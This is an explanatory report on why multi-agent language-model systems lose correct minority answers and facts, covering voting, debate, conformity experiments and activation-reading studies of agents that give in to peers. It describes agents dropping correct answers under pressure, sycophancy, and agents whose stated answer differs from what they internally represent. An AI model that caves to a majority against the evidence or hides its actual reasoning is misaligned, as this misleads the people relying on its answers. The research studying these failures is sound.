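# How multi-agent language-model systems lose correct minority answers and important information

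## How groups of language-model agents reach an answer and what can go missing

A large language model is a program that responds to text with more text. An agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own instructions and context (the text it can read when it replies). Developers increasingly have several agents work on the same question, then merge their results into one answer.

One reason to use several agents is to reduce random errors. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs, and taking the most common answer from five runs cancels out some of the mistakes. The other reason is to divide the work, because one agent can hold documents that the others lack. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) give the example of a computer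 failure whose cause can be found only by combining network logs, hardware sensor readings and software errors, each monitored by a different agent.

Such groups sometimes give a wrong answer although one member had the right one, or had the fact that would have settled the matter.

### From five answers to one

In a typical system, the agents first answer separately. In many designs, they then discuss their answers. Finally, a vote or another agent turns the results into one answer. A made-up medical case shows how each step can affect a correct diagnosis.

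A patient has had three weeks of tiredness, nausea and dizziness on standing. Five agents, A to E, must name the most likely cause. All five have the patient's history and examination notes, but only A has the laboratory report, which shows a morning level of the hormone cortisol far below normal. The right diagnosis is adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands produce too little cortisol. A gives this answer because of the cortisol value. B gives the same answer because the notes mention darkened skin, but has little confidence in it. C, D and E answer that the patient has a lingering stomach infection.

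The simplest way to combine the agents' answers is a majority vote, which returns the most frequent one. Here that is the infection, by three votes to two, so the group loses the correct diagnosis before any agent has read another's reply.

Some systems weight each vote by the agent's reported confidence. If A reports 95%, B 60% and the other three 50% each, adrenal insufficiency wins by 1.55 to 1.50. If the other three each report 70% instead, it loses by 1.55 to 2.10, though nothing about the patient has changed. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison of plain votes, votes weighted by raw confidence and votes weighted by calibrated confidence (confidence adjusted to match how often the agents are right). Weighting by calibrated confidence did slightly better than the other two methods.

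In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's answers before their answers are counted. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Each agent first answers alone. It then receives the question again, along with its own last reply and everyone else's, and a prompt to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice" and give an updated answer. If the replies are too long for the agent's context, another call to the model summarizes them first. The exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds (two in the paper's experiments), and then the majority answer wins.

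The discussion can lead the group to the correct diagnosis. If A's reply quotes the cortisol value, C, D and E read a fact they lacked and have a good reason to change their answers. But suppose A writes only that adrenal insufficiency is the most likely cause, or a summary leaves out the cortisol value. C, D and E then see two agents that disagree with them and no new evidence. B, which had little confidence in its answer, switches to the infection diagnosis. In the next round, A faces four opposing answers and switches too. The final vote is five to nothing for the wrong diagnosis, and anyone who sees only that vote will take it for strong agreement.

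Many systems instead end with a synthesizer, an agent that reads all the replies and writes the group's answer. It can do better than a vote because it may take into account that A's reply is based on a measurement. But it can also write that most of the team favors an infection while a minority raised a hormonal cause, and leave out the cortisol value. A doctor or another agent reading that report cannot recover the value from it.

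### The hope that discussion corrects errors

The hope that debate improves answers comes largely from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023), which proposed that agents answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own. With three agents and two rounds, debate got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the single agent scored 77%, the vote 81% and the debate 85%. Voting alone therefore accounted for half of the gain on the word problems, but only 2 of the almost 15 points gained on arithmetic. Some debates ended with the agents confidently agreeing on a wrong answer, and the paper describes the agents as "agreeable".

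Later researchers attributed more of the gain to voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran groups of five agents on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best of nine debate variants 73.8%. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. When a central agent merged the replies in each round, the average was lower than a single agent's on both models. Even on arithmetic, where Du and colleagues had seen a large gain, the vote reached 99% with the Qwen model and no form of debate exceeded 84%. The two studies used different models and numbers of agents, so both results may be correct.

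Choi and colleagues explain their result with a small mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the sum of the weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent, itself included, that gave that answer. Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each has a 40% chance of being right. On average, two of the five will answer correctly, which changes each agent's weights to 4 and 6 and leaves the chance at 40%. The chance rises if more than two answer correctly and falls if fewer do, but its expected value after the round is the same as its value before, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

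The model counts answers but leaves out the reasons for them, so it doesn't cover a case where one laboratory value convinces three agents at once. The theorem therefore applies only to debates in which agents respond solely to how many others hold an answer, and only experiments can show how close real debates come to that. Some do worse than a martingale would. Wynn and colleagues found debates that lowered accuracy, as agents gave up correct answers after reading their peers' replies.

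### Older evidence from human groups

Psychologists had met both of the patient's problems, the dissenter who gives in and the fact that stays unspoken, long before language models existed.

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one member of each group were working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students who did not know this answered incorrectly on 36.8% of those trials, while people who judged the lines alone did so on fewer than 1%. About a quarter of the 123 students never agreed with the wrong answer, and roughly as many agreed with it on eight or more of the 12 trials.

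Asch told the majority not to argue, so the students heard answers without reasons. The experiment therefore isolates conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because of the evidence they give. In the example, A is alone against the rest of the group, as Asch's student was, only after B gives in.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied facts that group members know but don't mention. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student-body president. The strongest candidate's full profile had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival's had four of each. Of the 18 groups whose members all read the full profiles, 83% chose him. In 38 other groups, each member read all four of his bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each member. The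 four students still had the complete profile between them, and the experimenters had warned them that the others might have different information. Only 18% of these groups chose him.

Their explanation is that people tend to bring up what supports the choice they already favor, and that a fact known to more members has more chances to come up. For example, if each agent that knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one agent, like the cortisol value, comes up 40% of the time. A fact known to all five, like the nausea, comes up 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

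Members' initial preferences also mattered. A candidate whom three of the four members preferred at the start won in 24 of 25 groups. When the facts were divided among members, seven groups chose the strongest candidate, and all seven had, by chance, started with at least two members who already preferred him. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998) found the same preference for shared information among physicians. When three-person teams discussed hypothetical cases, facts that all three physicians knew came up more often and earlier than facts that only one knew.

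Researchers can test language-model agents with the same experimental design used for human groups. They give one member a known answer or fact, let the group talk, and check whether it survives the discussion. The human results don't prove that language models fail for the same reasons, since an agent doesn't have to face classmates after the session.

### Failures that look alike from outside

Suppose the five agents report a stomach infection, and someone wants to know what went wrong.

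The failure may have been minority suppression, in which a correct minority answer is present at some step but the group's final answer is the majority's wrong one. This fits the example so far, in which A and B were right at the start. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, apply much the same test to simulated medical teams. They count a wrong final answer as suppression only if a correct minority position appeared earlier and the step that merges or decides then kept the majority's answer.

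The failure may have been information loss, in which one agent held a decisive fact that never reached the step where the group settled its answer. This can happen even when no agent dissents. A could have had the cortisol value in its context, missed what it meant and voted for the infection with everyone else. The group would then have been unanimous from the first round, with no minority to protect, yet sharing the cortisol value might have been enough for B to reach the correct diagnosis, because B already knew about the darkened skin.

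The cause may instead have been shared error, a mistake that most or all of the agents make independently, often because they run on the same model. Suppose all five agents have the laboratory report and misread the cortisol level as normal. Voting cannot select the correct answer, and messages cannot pass it on, because no agent has reached it. In the two earlier cases, by contrast, the group had what it needed but failed to use it.

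A real case can involve more than one of these problems. In the example, the correct minority loses partly because no agent mentions the value, so suppression and information loss occur together. C, D and E may also agree only because the same model produced all three replies, in which case their three votes provide little more evidence than one.

Final accuracy cannot distinguish between these failures, because it only compares the group's last answer with the answer key. It also combines gains and losses into one score. If discussion corrects eight wrong answers out of a hundred questions but changes eight correct answers to wrong ones, accuracy stays the same.

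Researchers need other records to find out why a group answered wrongly. The agents' first answers show whether a correct minority existed. Comparing the messages with a list of which agent held which fact shows where a fact was lost. To rule out inability, researchers use a full-information control, in which one agent gets all the facts at once. Li and colleagues ran this control on 15 models, which averaged 80.7% accuracy as single agents with all the facts and 30.1% as groups with the facts divided. Most of that gap cannot come from questions that were too hard for the models.

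These failures need different repairs. A better voting rule might rescue A and B but would not recover a value that no agent mentions, and fuller messages would not correct a mistake that five agents share.

### What a failure rate counts

The reported rate of minority suppression depends on which questions a study uses as the denominator. Suppose a group answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On 80 questions, a correct minority existed at the start, and in 40 of these the wrong majority prevailed. Those 40 failures are 4% of all questions, 20% of the wrong answers, and 50% of the questions that started with a correct minority.

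All three rates are accurate, but they measure different things. The 4% is the most that accuracy could rise if suppression stopped and nothing else changed. The 20% is the share of the group's errors caused by suppression. Only the 50% describes how the group treats a correct minority, and it does not show that the group should defer to minorities more often, since most minorities may be wrong.

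Comparing systems by the share of all questions on which they override a correct dissenter can easily mislead. A group whose agents seldom disagree will have a low rate even if it overrides every correct dissenter.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference in Zhu and colleagues' study of simulated medical teams. They found suppression in 5.11% of the cases they examined, but at 17% to 19% of the synthesis and decision steps in second and third rounds. Relatively few cases reach those rounds, and those that do are probably the ones on which the agents had not settled early. Neither figure is a share of the cases in which a minority was correct. Both also exclude one of the six multi-agent systems that the researchers studied. That system ends in a direct vote count and produces no explanation to examine, although a vote count can also override a correct minority.

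Retention is the share of specified facts still present in the output of a later step, so it depends on which facts the researcher specifies. If a summary of the patient's file keeps 19 of 20 facts but omits the decisive one, the cortisol value, retention is 95% when measured over all 20 facts and zero when measured over the decisive fact alone.

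## Debates in which correct agents change to wrong answers

In the medical example, B starts with the correct diagnosis and drops it when three other agents disagree. Several research teams have counted how often this happens in real debates and how often agents change from a wrong answer to the correct one.

### Correct answers lost and gained

Wynn and colleagues built groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini (the strongest model on its own), Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B (the weakest). They tested all ten combinations on CommonSenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), and GSM8K (math word problems). For each group, they compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a majority vote after two rounds of debate.

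Debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points, as well as seven groups on MMLU and four on GSM8K. The largest loss was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Having a majority of strong agents did not reliably prevent losses. Two GPT-4o-mini agents and one Mistral agent did worse after debate on all three benchmarks, though by no more than 2.2 points. Standard errors are as high as about four points, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Some mixed groups improved. The group with one agent of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU.

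Wynn and colleagues followed individual agents and found more changes from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. This could happen even if the agents found wrong answers no more convincing than correct ones. If 75 of 100 agents start out correct, for example, 75 can change to a wrong answer and only 25 can change to a correct one.

To see the effect on accuracy, one needs both kinds of change in one table. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of one model debate each question for three rounds, and compared the group's first majority with its last. These are their results for the model GLM-4.6 on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU:

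| | Correct after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority correct at the start | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Majority wrong at the start | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Of 200 majority answers, debate changed six from correct to wrong and five from wrong to correct, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. A wrong majority was more likely to become correct (5 of 48, or 10.4%) than a correct majority was to become wrong (6 of 152, or 3.9%), but accuracy still fell because more than three times as many majorities started out correct.

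Suppose a share *p* of majorities start out correct, and debate makes a share *h* of those wrong and corrects a share *r* of the rest. Accuracy then changes by (1 − *p*)*r* − *ph*. When half the majorities start out correct, debate helps if *r* is larger than *h*. When 76% do, *r* must be more than about 3.2 times *h* for debate to help, but for GLM-4.6 it was only 2.6 times *h*.

In Li, Liu and Yuen's main experiment of 6,925 debates, keeping every group's first majority answer would have prevented 251 losses of a correct answer but given up 804 gains, a net loss of 553 correct answers, or 8.0% of the debates. How often agents change their answers is a poor predictor of the outcome. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers about equally often, yet the Sonnet groups lost 2.2% of their correct majorities and the Llama groups lost 8.5%. Some of these gains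 and losses may be artifacts, because the study broke ties alphabetically and about one vote in ten was tied in the subset checked.

### Agents in the majority and in the minority

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which every player is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents read the players' statements and a hint, and must work out everyone's role. Each agent first proposes a full solution alone. The group then discusses one player at a time, and after each discussion every agent writes a new full solution. At the end, the agents vote on each player's role. Most teams had three agents, and the models included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

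During these debates, the share of puzzles that the group solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Logic puzzles may suit debate better than questions about everyday knowledge, because an agent can check a proposed solution against the players' statements. However, the procedure also gave each agent more attempts (five more full solutions on a four-player puzzle), and Wu and colleagues did not include a comparison group that made those attempts alone.

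They also grouped agents by their position before each discussion. With every model, agents that started in a correct majority were still correct afterwards in more than 97% of cases. Agents that started in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents ended up correct in 34.4% of such cases, GPT-5 mini agents in 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents in one team in only 3.6%.

Agents in a correct minority stayed correct more often than agents in a wrong minority became correct. Simple conformity would produce the opposite pattern, because an agent that always joined the majority would abandon every correct minority answer and would correct a wrong one whenever the majority was correct.

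Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign that agents favor their own first answer. Agents can do this without being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. An agent that keeps its answer 70% of the time, whatever the answer is, will stay correct in 70% of cases where its minority answer is correct and become correct in at most 30% of cases where its minority answer is wrong.

This is compatible with another result from Wynn and colleagues, who found that agents were most likely to give up a correct answer when no other agent shared it. A lone agent can give in more often than a supported one and still keep its answer most of the time.

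Wu and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to good reasons. They had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the agents' arguments. When agents followed highly rated arguments, they ended up correct in over 90% of cases. When they did not, most models were correct in less than 55% of cases. But DeepSeek-R1 had the correct solution in its prompt, so it may have rated some arguments as sound partly because they led to the right role.

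### Debate compared with working alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) did include agents that revised their answers alone. Each group had ten identical agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B. Every agent answered once and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and short explanations of the nine others before revising. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it read explanations that agents had written for unrelated problems, to isolate the effect of a longer prompt. In all three conditions, the most common answer became the group's answer.

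On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with unusually large numbers, Qwen agents that debated scored lower than agents that revised their answers without discussing the problem. A single agent answering once was correct 25.6% of the time. The debating group reached 58.8%, the group whose agents revised alone reached 61.0%, and the group that read about unrelated problems reached 63.2%.

Counting changed answers would also have been misleading. The Qwen agents did better without debate, even though in debate they fixed 18.8% of their wrong answers and gave up only 6.9% of their correct ones. On difficult MMLU questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic, Qwen scored 60.7% with debate and 66.7% with self-correction. Llama also did slightly worse with debate on both sets, though those differences could be due to chance. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of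 words that models read and write) as self-correction.

The study's most dramatic result, on GSM-Hard, is its least reliable. Ministral agents lost 70.0% of their correct answers during debate, and the group's accuracy was 20.7%, compared with 48.3% with self-correction. But Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each reply to 350 tokens, and Ministral's replies grew longer when it read its peers' explanations. In a test on MMLU questions with the same limit, 82.2% of its answers were invalid because the replies were cut off. The researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for MMLU but not for GSM-Hard, so many of the correct answers counted as abandoned on GSM-Hard may have been lost because replies were cut off before the agents stated their answers.

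Other comparisons between debating and working alone gave mixed results. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), Qwen agents agreed on a wrong answer in 13.7% of cases after debating, against 8.8% after reflecting alone. But Li, Liu and Yuen found that, across eleven setups with models that reason at length before answering, agents that debated ended with more correct answers than agents that revised privately. The advantage of working alone in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments may therefore be specific to small models that don't reason at length.

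### What a changed answer proves

The transcript shows that B read the other agents' answers and then changed its diagnosis from adrenal insufficiency to an infection. There are at least four possible reasons. B might have answered differently on a second try anyway. Seeing the other diagnosis in its prompt might have been enough, whoever had suggested it. B might have given in because most of the group disagreed. Or another agent might have made a plausible argument for an infection.

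Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the prompt at a time:

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Random re-answering | Ask the agent again without showing it any other answers |
| Mere exposure to another answer | Insert the other answer without naming a speaker, and compare with asking again |
| Social pressure | Attribute the inserted answer to other agents or people, and compare with the version that names no speaker |
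| Persuasion by a plausible argument | Keep the answer and its speaker fixed, add reasons for the answer, and compare with text that gives no real reasons |

### Asking again without other agents

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits answer changes into components by comparing three parallel versions of a second round of answers. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. In each version of the second round, every agent started from its first answer and answered again after seeing nothing from the other agents, only their answers, or their answers with reasons.

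Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of the pairs when they saw no other answers, in 46.9% when they saw the other agents' answers, and in 50.6% when they also saw the reasons. A researcher who ran only the ordinary debate might have attributed all of those changes to the other agents.

Hao and colleagues count a change as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer when asked again alone, but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. Of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer alone, 960 (29.3%) met this definition. In another 487, the agent kept its answer both alone and after seeing the bare answers, but switched to another agent's answer after seeing reasons. The table divides each component by the direction of the change. The last column is the number of correct answers gained minus the number lost.

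| When the agent changed | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to another wrong answer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When asked again alone | 452 | 727 | 744 | +275 |
| Only after seeing others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 | +54 |
| Only after seeing others' reasons | 166 | 146 | 175 | −20 |

In this table, a net gain of 275 correct answers raised individual accuracy on these pairs by 5.3 percentage points, from 36.9% to 42.2%. Most of the improvement came from agents thinking again. Conformity in the strict sense added about one point, and the changes that required reasons slightly lowered accuracy.

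Debate improved the group's majority vote no more than self-reflection, in which agents answered again without discussion. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was correct 76.2% of the time at first and 77.35% after either self-reflection or debate. Compared with self-reflection, debate corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

One reason is that many wrong agents had no correct agent to learn from. Of the wrong agents that kept their answer when asked again alone, 49.2% had no correct agent in their group, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. In 98 pairs, an agent had a correct answer, kept it when asked again alone, and had no other agent on its side. After seeing the others' answers, 68.4% of these agents switched to a wrong answer, and after seeing reasons, 95.9% did. When three of the other four agents agreed with the correct agent, it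 switched only about 6% of the time in either condition. GPT-4o therefore kept lone correct answers far less often than the results of Wu and colleagues might suggest, though the task and the models differ.

The agents disagreed on 105 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. When asked those questions again alone, they changed 39.2% of their answers. Of the 319 answers that stayed the same, 93 changed during debate in a way that met the definition of strict conformity. In those 93 cases, 26 correct answers became wrong and 40 wrong answers became correct. These are too few changes to establish that the net gain was more than chance.

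The size of the random component depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. In a separate test on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. On MMLU-Pro questions where each model's own group of agents disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when asked again alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it could see the other agents' answers, so the group seems to have made its answers more stable.

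The method probably overstates strict conformity somewhat, because the researchers retest each agent alone only once. An agent that kept its answer in that test might have changed it in another, so some of the changes counted as conformity may be random ones that happened to match another agent's answer.

### The same answer without a speaker

Even when an agent changes its answer only after seeing other answers, it may not be responding to a group. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether the text of an answer is enough to cause such a change. They used seven sets of questions and six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (values learned in training). After a model answered a multiple-choice question, the researchers inserted six lines into the prompt and asked again. In the main condition, each line simply asserted the wrong option that the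 model had considered most likely, for example "The answer is B."

Inserting lines that asserted a wrong option turned 66.5% of the correct answers into wrong ones. A plain request to check the answer changed 10.3%, and six neutral lines, such as a reminder to read the question carefully, changed 19.7%. When the inserted lines asserted an option that did not exist, the rate was only 15.2%. Longer prompts and answer-like text therefore don't explain the effect, and the models needed an existing option to switch to. When the lines asserted the correct option, 63.1% of wrong answers became correct.

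When the six lines repeated the correct answer, models that had already chosen it still switched away in 25.7% of cases. Nothing in the prompt recommended another answer, so part of the effect seems to be disruption from the repeated lines themselves.

Attributing the lines to speakers sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the share of correct answers that the models gave up. The share was 66.5% with no speakers, 57.4% with a label such as "Person 1" before each line, 66.8% with named speakers who talked in a conversational way, and 79.4% with a panel of expert professors. In a smaller test, two of the models gave up 91.6% of their correct answers after a single unattributed line and 51.3% after a line from a single named speaker.

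The models in this experiment were all small and had to pick an option immediately, without writing out any reasoning. In a real debate, agents usually write an explanation before they answer, and the other replies are rarely one sentence repeated six times. The 66.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often debating agents would give in to unattributed text. But the experiment shows that researchers can't assume every switch to a majority's answer is a response to the majority.

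### Arguments and social pressure

To test the effect of arguments, Hao and colleagues had one other agent present a wrong answer to GPT-4o in four ways. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when the other agent gave only its answer, 64.8% when it insisted that the answer was correct, 78.2% when it added general text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when it gave a plausible but false argument about the question. These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary debates because the researchers deliberately selected cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to change its answer.

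The general text made GPT-4o more likely to switch to the wrong answer, but it made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to, lowering its rate from 23.8% to 11.8%. All three models tested switched more often after the false argument than after the general text, by 8.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 18.0 for Qwen3-Plus and 25.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This suggests that the content of an argument matters, although the false arguments were also about 100 tokens longer.

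There is only weak evidence that larger groups have more influence, as one might expect if models responded mainly to social pressure. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer on GSM-Hard 69.4% of the time when they read two other replies and 73.4% when they read nine. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that ten other participants often had no more influence than five. All the models in that study conformed when the suggested answer was close to their own, but hardly at all when it was far from it.

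Asking agents for a private answer as well as a public one tests social pressure more directly. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents give both in every round, knowing that the others will see only the public answer. If an agent joins the majority in public but keeps its own answer in private, the others' arguments have not persuaded it. An agent that changes both answers may have been persuaded, or it may have reacted only to seeing the others' answers. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for such hidden disagreement by reading the model's internal state while it answered.

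Newer models differ in how they respond to pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the prompt included someone's opinion, but gave up wrong answers more readily when the prompt only expressed doubt. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones even when the speaker sounded fairly confident.

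Simple instructions to resist the group have not solved the problem. Wynn and colleagues told agents that a correct answer would earn them a payoff, but in many cases the agents gave up even more correct answers than before. Hao and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged independence. Accuracy rose by 14.6 points among agents at the highest risk of switching when the researchers used the answer key to select correct agents that had held firm alone and gave the prompt to this high-risk group.

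Because a real system can't check which agents are correct, Hao and colleagues also gave the prompt to the 20% of agents that seemed most likely to switch, whether or not they were correct. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

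## What an agent still represents after it gives in

When B drops its correct diagnosis in the medical example, the transcript records only the new answer. It doesn't show whether the model behind B may still be computing something that supports the first diagnosis while B writes "infection". Asking B in private cannot fully settle this, because a private answer is also text the model writes in response to a prompt. Two studies from 2026 instead examined activations, the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and choosing a word.

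### A question with an unstated step

Ni and Zou gave agents statements that take two steps to complete. For "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model must get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. They call the middle item, here Spain, the bridge. No participant writes the bridge, so a trace of Spain in the activations cannot have been copied from the conversation.

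The agent first completes the statement alone. Three peers then all answer "Rome", and a moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again. The researchers scripted the peers' answers, as Asch did with his confederates. The wrong answer, "Rome", comes from a different fact, whose bridge is Italy.

An agent can only retain a bridge that its model knows, so the researchers tested each model only on facts for which it could complete the first step, the second step and the whole statement. These made up 3% to 9% of a collection of 45,595 facts, depending on the model. The researchers also excluded every agent whose first answer was wrong.

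They chose this design after a simpler one failed. They had first tried to read the agent's own answer, a multiple-choice letter, from its activations. To check the method, a coordinator ordered agents to report a letter that the researchers knew differed from the agents' own answers. In 1,000 such cases, the method never ranked the agent's own letter first. Since it missed these known disagreements, finding no disagreement in other cases would not show that an agent had been persuaded.

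Ni and Zou pre-registered the new tests. For each model, they used one set of facts to choose the layers to examine, the types of question and the hypotheses, and recorded these choices before collecting results on a second set. This stopped them from picking whichever layers gave the most striking result. They did change the rule for choosing layers from one model to the next, and recorded each change.

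### Turning activations into ranked words

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it holds a long list of numbers that every layer updates. After the last layer, a fixed conversion turns the list into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and tokens with high scores are likely to come next.

The logit lens applies this final conversion to the numbers from an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there, and produces a ranked list of words. The method assumes that earlier layers encode words the same way the last layer does. When an earlier layer encodes them differently, the list is hard to interpret.

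Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. They measured how small changes to the numbers in one layer alter the numbers in the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave them a table of effects, the matrix *J*, for each layer. If *h* is the list of numbers at a layer, *norm* a standard rescaling and *W* the final conversion, the two lenses compute these scores:

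- Logit lens: *W* · norm(*h*)
- Jacobian lens: *W* · norm(*J h*)

So the logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves the numbers unchanged. The words at the top of the Jacobian lens's list are those that the activations tend to make the model write, now or later, across many contexts.

The lens can reveal steps that a model uses but doesn't write down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the part of the activations that represented "spider" for the part that represented "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

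In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. A post on the forum LessWrong, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the method on a small model from 2019.

Ni and Zou applied both lenses at the point where the agent begins its second answer. In each chosen layer, they checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens from a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They did the same for a control entity, the bridge of an unrelated fact that no one had brought up. The score is the share of checks in which the real bridge made the top 100 minus the same share for the control, so it does not measure how many agents secretly disagree. If Spain, the real bridge, made the top 100 in 88% of checks and Norway, the control, did in 3%, the score would be 0.85. A score of zero would mean that Spain appeared no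 more often than Norway.

### Readings from agents that gave in

The researchers tested two Qwen models, one Llama model and one of Google's Gemma models, all open-weight. The table shows how often agents switched to their peers' answer and, for those that switched, the Jacobian lens score for the original bridge. The last two columns come from a second test in which the agent could not see its own earlier answer.

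| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When agents could see the earlier answer, those running on three of the four models still represented the bridge to some degree while giving an answer that did not fit it. Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters. Qwen3.5-4B's score of 0.85 comes from only 54 agents, because that model seldom gave in.

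Agents that gave in still scored lower than agents whose peers had agreed with them. On the same questions, they scored 89% as high for Qwen3.5-4B, 52% for Qwen3.6-27B, 28% for Gemma and 6% for Llama.

In the table, models that gave in more often did not consistently retain less. The model that gave in most often lost the most of its usual score, and the one that gave in least often lost the least, but Gemma gave in less often than Qwen3.6-27B and lost more. The comparison is also limited because the researchers used different layers for each model and a different prompt format for Llama.

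The logit lens found much less in the same agents, scoring 0.06 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.05 for Gemma and 0.00 for Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison favors the Jacobian lens for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama because Ni and Zou chose layers in which it had done better on the first set of facts. Gemma is a fairer test because they chose its layers without looking at the logit lens. They predicted no difference between the lenses for Gemma, but the Jacobian lens scored 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the logit lens. However, when they dropped the top-100 cutoff and compared ranks directly, the logit lens separated Gemma's bridge from the control slightly better than the Jacobian lens did.

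The second test checked whether agents still represented the bridge only because their first answer was in the prompt, since a model that reads "Madrid" can work backward to Spain. The researchers replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". Agents that gave in still represented the bridge in all four models, so a model can compute it from the question alone while it writes the majority's answer.

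Hiding an agent's first answer also changed how often it gave in. For Qwen3.5-4B, the share that gave in rose from 8% to 89%, so its apparent resistance to the group depended almost entirely on seeing its own words. Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B also gave in more often, while Llama gave in less often. Ni and Zou had not registered a prediction about these shares, but the comparison is clean because the two prompts differ only in the text of the agent's first reply. For designers of debate systems, whether agents see their own previous answers may matter more for some models than the number of peers.

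How often agents gave in also depended on what their peers claimed. When the peers named a wrong bridge ("The country is Italy") as well as a wrong capital, 52% of Gemma's agents gave in instead of 25%. When the peers named the right country but a wrong capital, Qwen3.6-27B's agents gave in 6% of the time instead of 39%.

### Limits of the readings

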